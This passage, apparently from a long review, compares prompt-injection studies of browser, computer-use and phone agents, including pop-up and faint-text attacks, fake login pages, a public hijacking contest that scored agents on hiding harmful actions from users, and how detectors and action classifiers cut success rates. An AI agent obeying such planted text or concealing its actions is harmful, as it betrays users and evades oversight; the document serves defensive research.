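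Cao and colleagues attribute it to similarity between the user's task and the attacker's. Nine of the ten injected tasks involve sending an email, which fits more naturally into a task that involves writing replies than one that only requires reading.

A user who asks the agent to reply to emails also gives it more authority. If an email asks for a document, sending the document is one way of doing what the user asked. The agent should still refuse to give private files to a stranger, but it has to judge that from the contents of the message. RedTeamCUA's results are consistent with this explanation, since most agents there almost never obeyed injected instructions when the user wanted only a report.

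The researchers conclude that agents are more likely to adopt an injected task the more closely it relates to the user's. One model and two requests are weak evidence for a general rule, and the news site is a counterexample. Summarising the news has nothing to do with filling in a form from a private file, yet every browser agent began the injected task in at least 94.7% of the news cases. In Anthropic's framework, the same request did have the lowest rates, 19.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cao and colleagues suggest this was because the task didn't call for the user's data and a pop-up of this kind looks out of place on a news site.

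Pop-ups may work differently from emails because an agent has to deal with a pop-up before it can see the page, whereas an agent summarising an inbox can read a malicious email and move on. In VPI-Bench, the site sends the agent to the real page after it interacts with the pop-up, so completing the form might look like the way to get there. Newer models seem to have learned to get past pop-ups more than they have learned to distrust messages. In Saban's small 2026 rerun, two of them attempted one of 30 pop-up attacks and five of 20 chat and email attacks.

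## Open-source GUI agents

Most of the agents compared so far run on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which outsiders can use only through a company's service. Open-source GUI agents also operate the windows, buttons and menus of a graphical user interface (GUI), but some or all of the agents' parts are free to download.

Some open-source GUI agents use models whose developers have published the weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can run them on their own hardware. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL are general vision-language models with open weights. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) describes three specialized models, UI-TARS-1.5, OpenCUA and GUI-Owl, whose developers trained Qwen2.5-VL further on large amounts of recorded screen use. In other agents, only the framework is open. Browser-Use, for example, can run both open and closed models, so an "open-source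 agent" may consist of open-source code and a closed model such as GPT-4o.

A downloaded model has no injection detectors or action reviewers unless the user adds them. An attacker can also practise injections on an exact copy of the model.

Open-source GUI agents are missing from the main comparisons largely because the available ones were too weak. When Liao and colleagues chose agents for RedTeamCUA, they had no access to OpenCUA, UI-TARS 2 or the 70-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS 1.5. The best open agent they could run was the 7-billion-parameter version, which they left out because it struggled to reach the right page, use the chat site or open files.

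### UI-TARS in VPI-Bench

Cao and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS and reported it separately from their main results. It attempted the injected task in 78.95% of shopping cases and 70% of chat cases, and completed none. These percentages match 15 of the 19 browser-only cases on the shopping site and 7 of the 10 on the chat site. GPT-5, running in Browser-Use, completed about 96% of the attacks it began on the same two sites.

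UI-TARS saw interface elements that did not exist, misclicked, and sometimes took the user's words to be about itself. In one chat case, a message asked for the user's bank details. The agent wrote that it should check its notes for the account number, but kept opening messages and never checked. Such runs are borderline between an attempt and a statement of intent, so the attempt rates may be somewhat overstated. Cao and colleagues saw no sign that the model could recognise a malicious task, and suggest that its small size may explain why it failed at basic steps.

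The attack success rate is therefore zero only because the agent failed to complete the attacks it attempted, and it doesn't measure how often the agent tries to obey injected instructions. A successor that tried as often but completed attacks as reliably as GPT-5 would have a success rate of 76% on the shopping site. The agent's completion rate is also uncertain, since with 22 attempts its 95% interval extends to about 15%.

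*Invisible Ink Threats* (2026) placed seven agents, including ones running Qwen3.7-plus, GLM-5V-Turbo and MiniMax-M3, directly on pages with injections. It counted an attack as successful if the agent showed an intent to carry out the harmful instruction, whether or not it finished. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average attack success rate of 75.2% in one of the test's prompt settings, so a capable agent can look very vulnerable too. Counting intent makes weak and strong agents easier to compare, because weak agents don't look safer just for failing to finish. However, it would also count an attack as successful if an agent like UI-TARS announced a harmful step but never took it.

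### When the attack takes one click

The other way is to make the injected action so easy that almost any agent can do it. *EVA* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used 252 tasks on static copies of Amazon, Gmail, Discord and YouTube, with a pop-up placed on the screen. The attack succeeded if the agent clicked the pop-up's target button instead of continuing with the user's task. Each test covered a single decision, so an agent could not fail partway through a series of steps.

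They tried simple fixed text first. They then improved the wording by using the agents' reactions to earlier versions.

| Model | Type | Fixed text | Revised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | Closed, general | 23.6% | 61.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Open, specialised | 25.6% | 59–85% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Open, general | 20.4% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Open, general | 16.2% | 68.4% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | Open, specialised | 4.1% | 59–85% |

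The ranges for UI-TARS and GUI-Owl are the overall range that Lu and colleagues give for the five models.

With 252 tasks, the 95% interval around a rate near 20% is about ±5 points, so the fixed-text results for UI-TARS, GPT-4V and Qwen3-VL are too close to rank. UI-TARS obeyed more often than Qwen2.5-VL, by a margin that would seldom arise by chance, and GUI-Owl obeyed much less often than any other model. UI-TARS and GUI-Owl were both made by training Qwen2.5-VL further on screen use, so these results give no reason to expect such training to make a small model safer or less safe in general.

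Pop-ups with fixed text succeeded against GUI-Owl 4.1% of the time, a far lower rate than for the other models, but revising the text raised the rate to at least 59%. Across the five models, turning a failed pop-up into a successful one took fewer than two rounds of revision on average. GUI-Owl's low initial rate may mean that it failed to detect the pop-ups rather than resisted their instructions.

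The newer Qwen model's rate was 4 points higher than the older one's with fixed text, which could be chance, and 16 points higher with revised text, which is very unlikely to be chance. The newer model in this family of small models did not show the resistance that Claude Opus 4.8 showed in RedTeamCUA.

Lu and colleagues also varied the position, size and colour of the pop-up while keeping the words the same. The success rate varied by at most 6.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.7 for GPT-4V. This agrees with the 2024 pop-up tests, in which agents almost never clicked a blank window.

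They propose an "alignment paradox", in which models with more safety training are more likely to obey text that imitates an authority. Their results give this limited support. GPT-4V, which they describe as having extensive alignment training, had the second-highest rate with fixed text but was near the bottom of the range with revised text.

### Phone agents that read and phone agents that obey

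Many open-source agents operate an Android phone, usually from a PC connected to it. *MIRAGE* (2026) measured how often such agents followed injections written to fit the surrounding posts, messages and product listings. Over 1,111 samples, the injections' success rates against five models ranged only from 23.0% to 30.2%. The rate was lowest for the open-weight Qwen3-VL-32B and highest for the closed-weight GPT-4o mini.

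The gap between those two is larger than chance would explain, but the attacker's goal and the app carrying the injected text mattered more than the model. Rates were 30% or more on Amazon, X, Facebook and Temu, which are full of posts and listings by other users, and lower on WhatsApp, Telegram, TikTok and Spotify. According to *MobileProbe* (2026), which tested three designs of phone agent, benchmarks with fixed injection points cover too few situations and can underestimate the risk.

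*(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, July 2026) reports much higher figures, but most of them measure something other than obedience. The researchers ran each of seven attacks 20 times on each of five open-source phone agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. Every agent was vulnerable to at least six of the attacks. All seven assume that the user has already installed a malicious app.

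| What the malicious app did | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed text too faint for people to notice | The model read the text | 18 to 20 of 20 trials for each of six models |
| Displayed text in parts of the screen that the phone's casing hides | The model read the text | All five agents |
| Displayed a fake login page | The agent tried to enter the user's credentials | 20 of 20 for all five agents |
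| Altered the agent's screenshot | The model recognised the added content | 19 or 20 of 20 for four agents |
| Intercepted text that the agent sent to the phone | The app captured private details | 20 of 20 for three agents |
| Monitored text fields through an accessibility service | The app captured private details | 20 of 20 for all five agents |
| Exploited the way the agent passes text to the PC | A harmless program opened on the PC | 20 of 20 for four agents |

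Three of these attacks counted as successful if the model could read or recognise what the app had added, even if it refused to follow an added instruction. The rates of 23% to 30% in MIRAGE suggest that models obey injected instructions much less often than they read them, although the two studies used different attacks.

The last three attacks exploit the framework's code or the phone's operating system. No model could have prevented the two that capture text, because the user had asked the agent to enter that text. The attack on the PC can depend on the model typing what the attacker planted, but properly written code would have treated it as ordinary text.

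AppAgent, AppAgentX and MobA all ran GPT-4o, so their code accounts for the differences in which attacks they resisted. AppAgent and AppAgentX resisted the interception of text but not the altered screenshots, and the reverse was true of MobA. Open-AutoGLM was the only agent to resist the attack on the PC. Each of these three faults was avoidable, since at least one of the five frameworks avoided it.

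Only the fake login page tests what the agent does when it is deceived. All five agents failed every trial (100 in total), but the page contained no instruction that went against the user's request. The user had asked the agent to log in, and it did so on the fake page. According to Zhang, Xie and colleagues, Android has no trusted sign that would let such an agent tell a genuine login page from a copy, so the platform is partly responsible for the failure.

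The study contains one clear case of an agent obeying planted text. In a separate demonstration, the researchers combined several attacks on AppAgent. Its model accepted a false system notice and later typed what another planted message told it to, and a command ran on the PC. The researchers give no success rate for the combined attack, so the demonstration shows that this can happen but not how often.

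The perfect scores also come from 20 trials of the same case, so the 95% confidence interval extends down to 84%. The researchers say they tested whether the attacks are feasible, not how often they would succeed. They did not test phone makers' built-in assistants, such as Samsung's Bixby.

The Hacker News found the vulnerable code for screenshots, text entry and PC commands still in the projects on 17 July 2026, after the flaws had been disclosed. Zhang told the site that the maintainers had not answered the team's private emails and that the team had no evidence of anyone using the attacks outside a controlled setting.

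### Weights, size or safeguards

Publishing a model's weights does not by itself seem to make it more likely to obey injected instructions. In VPI-Bench, the open-weight models Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 began the injected tasks about as often as the four closed models also tested in Browser-Use. In MIRAGE, an open model had the lowest rate, and in EVA, some open models had higher rates than GPT-4V and others had lower ones. However, the closed models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the tests compares an open model with the closed models that did best in 2026.

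Small size has a clearer effect, but mainly on whether an agent can finish an injected task. In VPI-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS began most of the injected tasks it encountered but completed none. Models of about the same size readily obeyed injected instructions in EVA, where one click was enough for the attack to succeed. Small models can also read planted text. A 9-billion-parameter phone model read the faint text in at least 18 of 20 trials, while GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 read it every time.

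Large models can also obey injected instructions. *Qwen-CUA* describes a model with 397 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active at a time, and injections succeeded against it in about a sixth of RedTeamCUA cases. Its advantage over Qwen3.7 may come partly from the reasoning setting rather than specialised training, because the team ran Qwen3.7 without its extended reasoning mode.

If an open agent does worse than a closed product, the most plausible reason is missing safeguards, although the evidence comes from closed models. In RedTeamCUA, Operator's checks stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and an open model has no such checks unless someone builds them. Open models may also lack training against injections. Developers can publish a model with such training, as Meta did with SecAlign, but the training alone did not stop that model from obeying many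 injections in RedTeamCUA.

A safeguard also has to work independently of the model it protects. Open-AutoGLM asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, but only when the model judges an action sensitive. Zhang, Xie and colleagues consider this insufficient, because an attack that changes what the model sees can make a harmful action look routine. An open agent would need a check based on the action itself, such as the reviewer that Ning and colleagues tested on RedTeamCUA. Running the full benchmark on the same open model with and without such a reviewer would show how much of the gap safeguards can close.

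## A public contest against thirteen models

In nearly all the tests described so far, researchers wrote the injections, sometimes with a program to revise the text. Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, instead invited the public to write them and offered $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Participants hijacked every model at least once.

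The UK AI Security Institute sponsored the contest, and several AI companies helped design the scenarios. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed to the analysis. Anthropic proposed the contest and advised on its design, and its models performed best. Participants are unlikely to have favoured them, because the site replaced the models' names with labels that it shuffled for each person.

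### What counted as a success

The agent called software functions in 18 of the contest's 41 scenarios, for instance to manage email or a smart home. It wrote code in 15 and used a computer in eight. The computer-use agents viewed screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard to operate simple web pages, such as a moderation dashboard or a booking system. The participant controlled one spot on the page, such as a sidebar or an advertisement. In one scenario, the user wanted a single pack of coffee, and the participant had to make the agent buy a three-pack.

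Each attempt began in the middle of a task, with a fixed record of the user's request and the agent's first steps. The injection was in the last thing the agent had read. Because of this decoupled design, an agent could not avoid the injection by failing before it got there. The agent then had one turn, in which it could take several actions. In computer use, a script checked whether it had clicked a particular element or opened a particular address. Such actions take little skill, so weak agents were less protected by an inability to carry out the attack, an effect that Evtimov and colleagues had found in WASP.

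An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer hid the action from the user, since users often read nothing else. A language model scored the answer from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, which always included concealment and sometimes required a false explanation, and the answer had to pass on all of them. Thirty-two scenarios used both the script and the language model as judges, seven used only the script and two used only the language model.

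The concealment rule makes these rates lower than they would be in a test that counted only the harmful action. Dziemian and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of tries and that about 53% of those also passed the second judge, which gives its overall rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had an overall rate of 0.5%, and 23.7% of its harmful actions passed the second judge, so it must have performed the harmful action in about 2% of tries. These figures are approximate because nine scenarios used only one judge. In roughly three quarters of the tries where Claude performed the harmful action, its answer gave the user some clue or left out the required false explanation. A clue may not help much if the agent has already sent a file or spent money.

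### Computer use

| Setting | Scenarios | Successful tries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | 4.82% | 4.68–4.96% |
| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% | 2.96–3.31% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% | 2.41–2.62% |

The published intervals are too narrow because they treat each try as independent. Their width implies about 38,000 tries in computer use, but these came from a few hundred people working on eight scenarios, often with slightly altered copies of the same text. A different set of eight scenarios could easily have moved the computer-use rate above the tool-use rate or below the coding rate.

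The 3.13% average also depends heavily on one model. Participants succeeded in 16.2% of their computer-use tries against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% of those against Claude Opus 4.5. The computer-use scenarios included only the ten models that could read images, and seem to have drawn a fifth to a quarter of the tries on those models. If that share holds for Gemini, then Gemini accounts for more than half of all computer-use successes, and the other nine models together averaged about 1.5%. On this rough estimate, Opus 4.5's computer-use rate was not far below the average for those nine, although its overall rate was the lowest in the contest.

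Attacks succeeded more often in computer use than in tool use against both Gemini (16.2% versus 8.9%) and Opus 4.5 (1.1% versus 0.6%). Dziemian and colleagues state that tool use was the most vulnerable setting for every model except Opus 4.5, but their figures for Gemini contradict this. The gap for Opus 4.5 is less certain than the gap for Gemini. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 in all, so its 1.1% rate in computer use probably represents a few dozen successes, and one or two inventive people could have produced most of them.

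The computer-use pages were artificial, which may have raised the rates. The researchers suspect that rates were low in the coding scenarios because these came from records of real programming sessions, which look more like the material used in safety training. They plan to build later computer-use scenarios from real records too.

### Why a rate per try is not a rate per case

Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 83% of cases in the RedTeamCUA series, but in only 1.1% of computer-use tries in the contest. Some of the gap arises because Liao and colleagues had picked the fifty attacks that worked best on earlier agents. The tasks also differed. RedTeamCUA's users asked the agent to follow instructions on a page, whereas an agent making a booking in the contest had no obvious reason to obey a sidebar or advertisement. Much of the gap, though, arises because the two percentages measure different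 things.

RedTeamCUA's success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack worked, and each case has finished attack text. The contest's rate counts every attempt, including drafts. Someone who succeeds only on the fiftieth version of an injection has a success rate of 2%, though a determined attacker would consider that scenario broken. Participants also chose which attempts to submit for judging. They submitted 67,634, about a quarter, and the rest count as failures, so the success rate was 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

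When the contest data are counted by scenario, the two models at the extremes look much closer together. The fourth row below comes from the judges' pass rates discussed earlier, and the ratios are approximate.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tries, all settings | 8.5% | 0.5% | 17 |
| Successful tries, computer use | 16.2% | 1.1% | 15 |
| Successful tries, tool use | 8.9% | 0.6% | 15 |
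| Tries in which the agent performed the harmful action | about 16% | about 2% | 8 |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 100% | 35% | 3 |

The last row covers 37 scenarios because the organisers left four trial scenarios out of their results. Participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. They made about 320 tries per scenario, so if every try had had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have succeeded in about 30 scenarios. The successes must have been concentrated in some scenarios, while the model resisted hundreds of tries in others.

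A separate Gray Swan benchmark, which uses attacks chosen for their strength, shows the same pattern as the number of tries grows. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the tries had been independent, the rates for ten and a hundred would have been 38% and 99%. A single try in that benchmark was about nine times as likely to work as an average try in the contest, which included beginners' efforts and early drafts.

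A fixed benchmark also gives every model the same text, whereas in the contest each model faced whatever its attackers thought of, so a difference between models could reflect a difference in the attackers' effort. The fifty most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and participants made 19,600 tries against Gemini but 12,000 against Opus 4.5. Most models, however, had between 130 and 160 attackers each, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to a model's rate. Successes also rose roughly in proportion to tries, so the extra tries on Gemini raised its count of successes but had little effect on its rate. Effort probably does not explain a seventeenfold gap, though it could explain some of the smaller ones.

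### Capability and model family

The researchers compared the rate at which attacks on each model succeeded with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so models with higher scores tended to be hijacked slightly less often. This is weak evidence, because with 13 models two unrelated quantities would produce a correlation at least that strong about 30% of the time (p = 0.3). Only a correlation beyond about 0.55 in either direction would have reached the usual threshold for significance. The 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so the data fit a strong protective effect of capability, no effect, or a modest harmful one.

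GPQA is also a poor proxy for the ability WASP's prediction was about, because a science quiz doesn't measure skill at carrying out the attacker's task on a computer. The success rates combine all three settings, and three of the 13 models never used a computer.

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training mattered more than its capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, yet their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. The Claude and GPT models had the lowest rates as groups. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) calls family "far more predictive". The evidence for that is weaker than the wording suggests, because the 13 models came from nine developers, and six of those developers had only one model each in the contest.

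Within the Claude family and Amazon's Nova family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models. The success rate was 0.5% against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, and it was lower against Nova 2 Lite than against the older and less capable Nova 1 Premier. The two GPT-5 models were too close in both capability and attack success rate to show a pattern. These comparisons can't isolate capability either, because a developer's bigger or newer models may also have had better training against injections. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more cautiously that attack success rates differed sharply between models and did not correlate uniformly with capability.

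### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attacker who can't experiment freely on a well-protected model could practise on a weaker one. To test how well this would work, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them again on all 13 models and two others. They left out the computer-use attacks for a model that could not read images.

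Attacks that had beaten resistant models usually worked on more vulnerable ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44% to 81% of runs on the other models. Of the 276 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, at most one worked on Opus 4.5 and about 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5, while 25% to 64% worked on more vulnerable models. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked 1% to 5% of the time on Opus 4.5, and only those that had beaten Sonnet 4.5 worked on it more than 10% of the time.

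The researchers think the asymmetry arises because attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models rely on simpler tricks. Differences between scenarios may account for part of it. The attacks from Opus 4.5 all come from the few scenarios in which it failed, and these may have been the easiest to attack on any model. The attacks from Qwen3 VL include scenarios in which no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would show how much of the asymmetry comes from the attacks themselves. Participants could also adapt a method that had worked on one model to others, which would make attacks look more transferable.

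One participant submitted 63 slightly different versions of a single template, and the template succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

The rerun also puts every model in front of the same text, as a fixed benchmark does, and this changed the order at the bottom:

| Model | Share of the attacks that worked when rerun |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
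| Kimi K2, reasoning off | 35% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning on | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to hijack in the contest by a wide margin, but it did better than Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier here. The set contains more attacks that had succeeded against weak models, with 344 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 for Opus 4.5, so it probably makes the strong ones look safer than they are. Even Opus 4.5's rate of 2.5% is due in large part to the attacks that had already succeeded against it. At least half of those worked again, and without them its rate would be between 1% and 2%.

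Attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% of the time against its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison favours the newer model, because 344 of the attacks were chosen for having beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for having beaten Gemini 3 Pro. But even if all 344 worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, removing them only lowers its rate to about 37%. Most of the improvement therefore seems real, although these rates combine all three settings and are not specific to computer use.

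### The conditions of the contest

Most models ran with reasoning off so that they could be compared with models that have none, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5 ran with it on. Only Kimi K2 was tested both ways, and it obeyed 30% of the rerun attacks with reasoning and 35% without. That probably understates the benefit, since 211 of the attacks had been chosen because they beat the reasoning version. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst even with reasoning on. Many users turn reasoning on in the models that were tested without it, and the contest's rates may be too high for them.

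The organisers also asked providers to turn off any filters that normally scan for attacks. The contest therefore tested models without the kind of layer that stopped most attacks on Operator. It had no confirmation checks either, so Gemini's 16.2% rate in computer use does not show how a product that asks the user before each purchase would perform.

The attackers had advantages that few real ones would have. They could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. That holds for an attacker of average skill with the same information, but not for a more skilled one, because the average includes thousands of weak attempts. Someone holding one of the 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 would have done far better than 1.1% against it, since at least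 half of them worked a second time. The single-turn format also kept attackers from planting something, watching the response and following up later in the same task.

Each attempt also ran only once, so an attack that succeeded by luck counts as much as a reliable one, and a failure counts even if a second run might have succeeded.

### Later rounds

Gray Swan planned to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios and current models, but has run it more often. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the round of late 2025 and five more in 2026, in the first quarter, April, June, July and August. If each round has new scenarios, a lower rate in a later round could come from easier pages, less skilled participants or stronger models. A fixed set of attacks would make a trend easier to see. Developers already use a benchmark drawn from the contest in this way, and Schneier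 on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5.

The same report describes a three-week Gray Swan bug bounty, a contest that pays people for finding flaws in "production agent harnesses", the frameworks in which companies sell their agents. Its results could show how much protection a finished product adds that was missing from the first contest.

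## What developers report from one generation to the next

Developers publish a system card with most major models. Anthropic's cards report how often injections succeed against several generations of Claude, with and without product safeguards, and compare Claude with rival models on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its public contests. But Anthropic sells the models it tests, and it has changed some of the tests between cards, so a lower figure in a newer card does not always mean a more resistant model.

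### Attempts and scenarios

In July 2026 Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 5 in 14 computer-use scenarios against Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its injections based on how models respond. Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario. The rate per attempt is the share of all 2,800 attempts that succeeded, and the rate per scenario is the share of the 14 scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

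With extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before acting, Opus 5 obeyed the injected instructions in 0.54% of Shade's attempts. All of the roughly 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where Shade succeeded in about 7.5% of its attempts. If every attempt had had the same 0.54% chance of success, Shade would have succeeded at least once in about nine scenarios, because the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0054)^200, or 66%.

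Gray Swan's benchmark instead measures the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts, up to 15. With 15 attempts, this would be 69% (1 − 0.925^15) for the weak scenario and close to zero for the other 13, an average of about 5%. The same attacks on one model can therefore give a rate of 0.5%, 5% or 7% (one scenario in 14), depending on the measure.

The rate per attempt matters most when an attacker plants one text on a public page that many agents will read. If the attacker can keep trying against one company's agent, it matters more whether that agent's task is one of the weak scenarios.

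### Computer use

The 2026 rows below are for models with extended thinking on. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet row comes from the older test of 176 tasks, not Shade's 14 scenarios. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, which reported in March 2026 that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which matches 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14.

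| Model | Figures published | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 26% | – | 12% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 17.8% | 11 of 14 | – | 8 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | June 2026 | 12.0% | 6 of 14 | 6.21% | 9 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
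| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |

Models obeyed injected instructions less often per attempt at each step in both the Opus and Sonnet lines, but the scenario counts are weaker evidence of improvement. Two equally resistant models would differ by as much as Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 (seven scenarios against one) only about 3% of the time. The differences in scenario counts between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, could easily be chance. Sonnet 5 obeyed less than a fifth as often per attempt as Sonnet 4.6, but an attacker who kept trying still broke four scenarios, down from six.

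In one outside study, by Xiong and colleagues, adaptive attacks also succeeded less often on Opus 4.8 than on Opus 4.6.

From Sonnet 4.6 onward, the safeguards in these tests were detectors that Anthropic calls probes, which inspect what a tool returns, such as a screenshot, before the model acts on it. They stopped between 28% (Opus 4.8) and 54% (Opus 5) of otherwise successful attempts. They did little to reduce the number of scenarios that Shade could break, and that number was higher with probes for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. A detector should not make a model easier to hijack, so these increases probably reflect differences between Shade's runs, which suggests that a difference of two or three scenarios is within the noise.

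Most of the improvement in computer use came from the models rather than the probes. Without probes, the attack success rate per attempt fell by 92% from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, while the probes stopped 28% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded on Opus 4.8.

The table leaves out the results without thinking because some were mislabelled. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that Gray Swan had found an error in evaluations for earlier cards. Thinking had been on in runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models because a default setting had changed. In the July card, Anthropic had presented Opus 5 as equally resistant in both modes (0.54% with thinking and 0.39% without), but the error probably makes that comparison meaningless.

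### Browser use

Anthropic's browser test is decoupled, with 129 environments in which the agent always sees the injection. A script checks whether the attack worked. The attackers, whom Anthropic describes as professional red-teamers, had ten attempts per environment, or 1,290 in total. The figures Anthropic published in 2025 come from a different test, in which an automated attacker had 100 attempts per environment. The 2026 rows are again for models with extended thinking.

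| Model | Figures published | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | November 2025 | 13.8% | – | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 13.8% | – | 1.9% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | November 2025 | 12.0% | – | 2.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 8.0% | – | 1.4% | – |
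| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | June 2026 | 50.7% | 98 of 129 | 1.16% | 7 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The attacks changed between the two tests, and no model appears in both, so the increase from 13.8% for Sonnet 4.5 to 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 does not show that the newer model was worse.

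In the 2026 test, the improvements from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 are both far too large to be chance. Sonnet 5's apparent lead over the larger Opus 5 depends on the measure. Per attempt, attacks succeeded four times as often against Opus 5. But at least one attack succeeded in 11 scenarios on Opus 5 and nine on Sonnet 5, a difference that chance easily explains. In the scenarios where attacks worked, they worked more reliably on Opus 5, which obeyed about 48 times in all, or about four times in ten tries per scenario. Sonnet 5 obeyed 12 times in all, usually only once per scenario.

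Resistance in one setting also did not guarantee resistance in another. Mythos 5 obeyed injected instructions in 0.82% of computer-use attempts, close to the best result, but in 29.7% of browser attempts. Letting a model think first did not always help either. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 81 browser scenarios with thinking and 60 without, a gap that would occur by chance about 1% of the time. In Anthropic's coding test, however, thinking cut the same model's attack success rate from 17.44% to 7.03%.

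### What the browser safeguards add

The safeguards in the July browser test, called auto mode, combine the probes with a classifier that reviews the agent's outgoing actions and blocks dangerous ones. An injection has to get past both. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no injections succeeded in the test, but added that this result holds only with auto mode on and that OpenAI had said in December that injection may never be fully solved.

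Opus 5's zero successful attacks with safeguards are weak evidence that the safeguards work, because only about 48 attempts succeeded without them. The older models provide a better test. Safeguards cut successful attacks from about 650 to about 15 against Sonnet 4.6, from about 400 to one against Opus 4.8, and from about 380 to zero against Mythos 5, a reduction of about 99% across the three models. At that rate, one would expect zero or one success against Opus 5, consistent with Anthropic's result.

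The safeguards made a much larger difference here than in computer use, where the probes alone cut successful attacks by at most about half. The action classifier may explain this, since the reviewer that Ning and colleagues tested also checked actions and stopped most attacks. The way the attacks were developed may also matter. In September Anthropic explained that the browser attacks came from testing Claude Opus 4.7 and that it then applied them to newer models. If the attackers worked against the bare model, they had no reason to disguise their attacks from the safeguards. An attacker who practised against auto mode might do better.

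The zero also has a margin of error, since the 95% interval for no successes in 129 scenarios extends to a true rate of about 2.8%.

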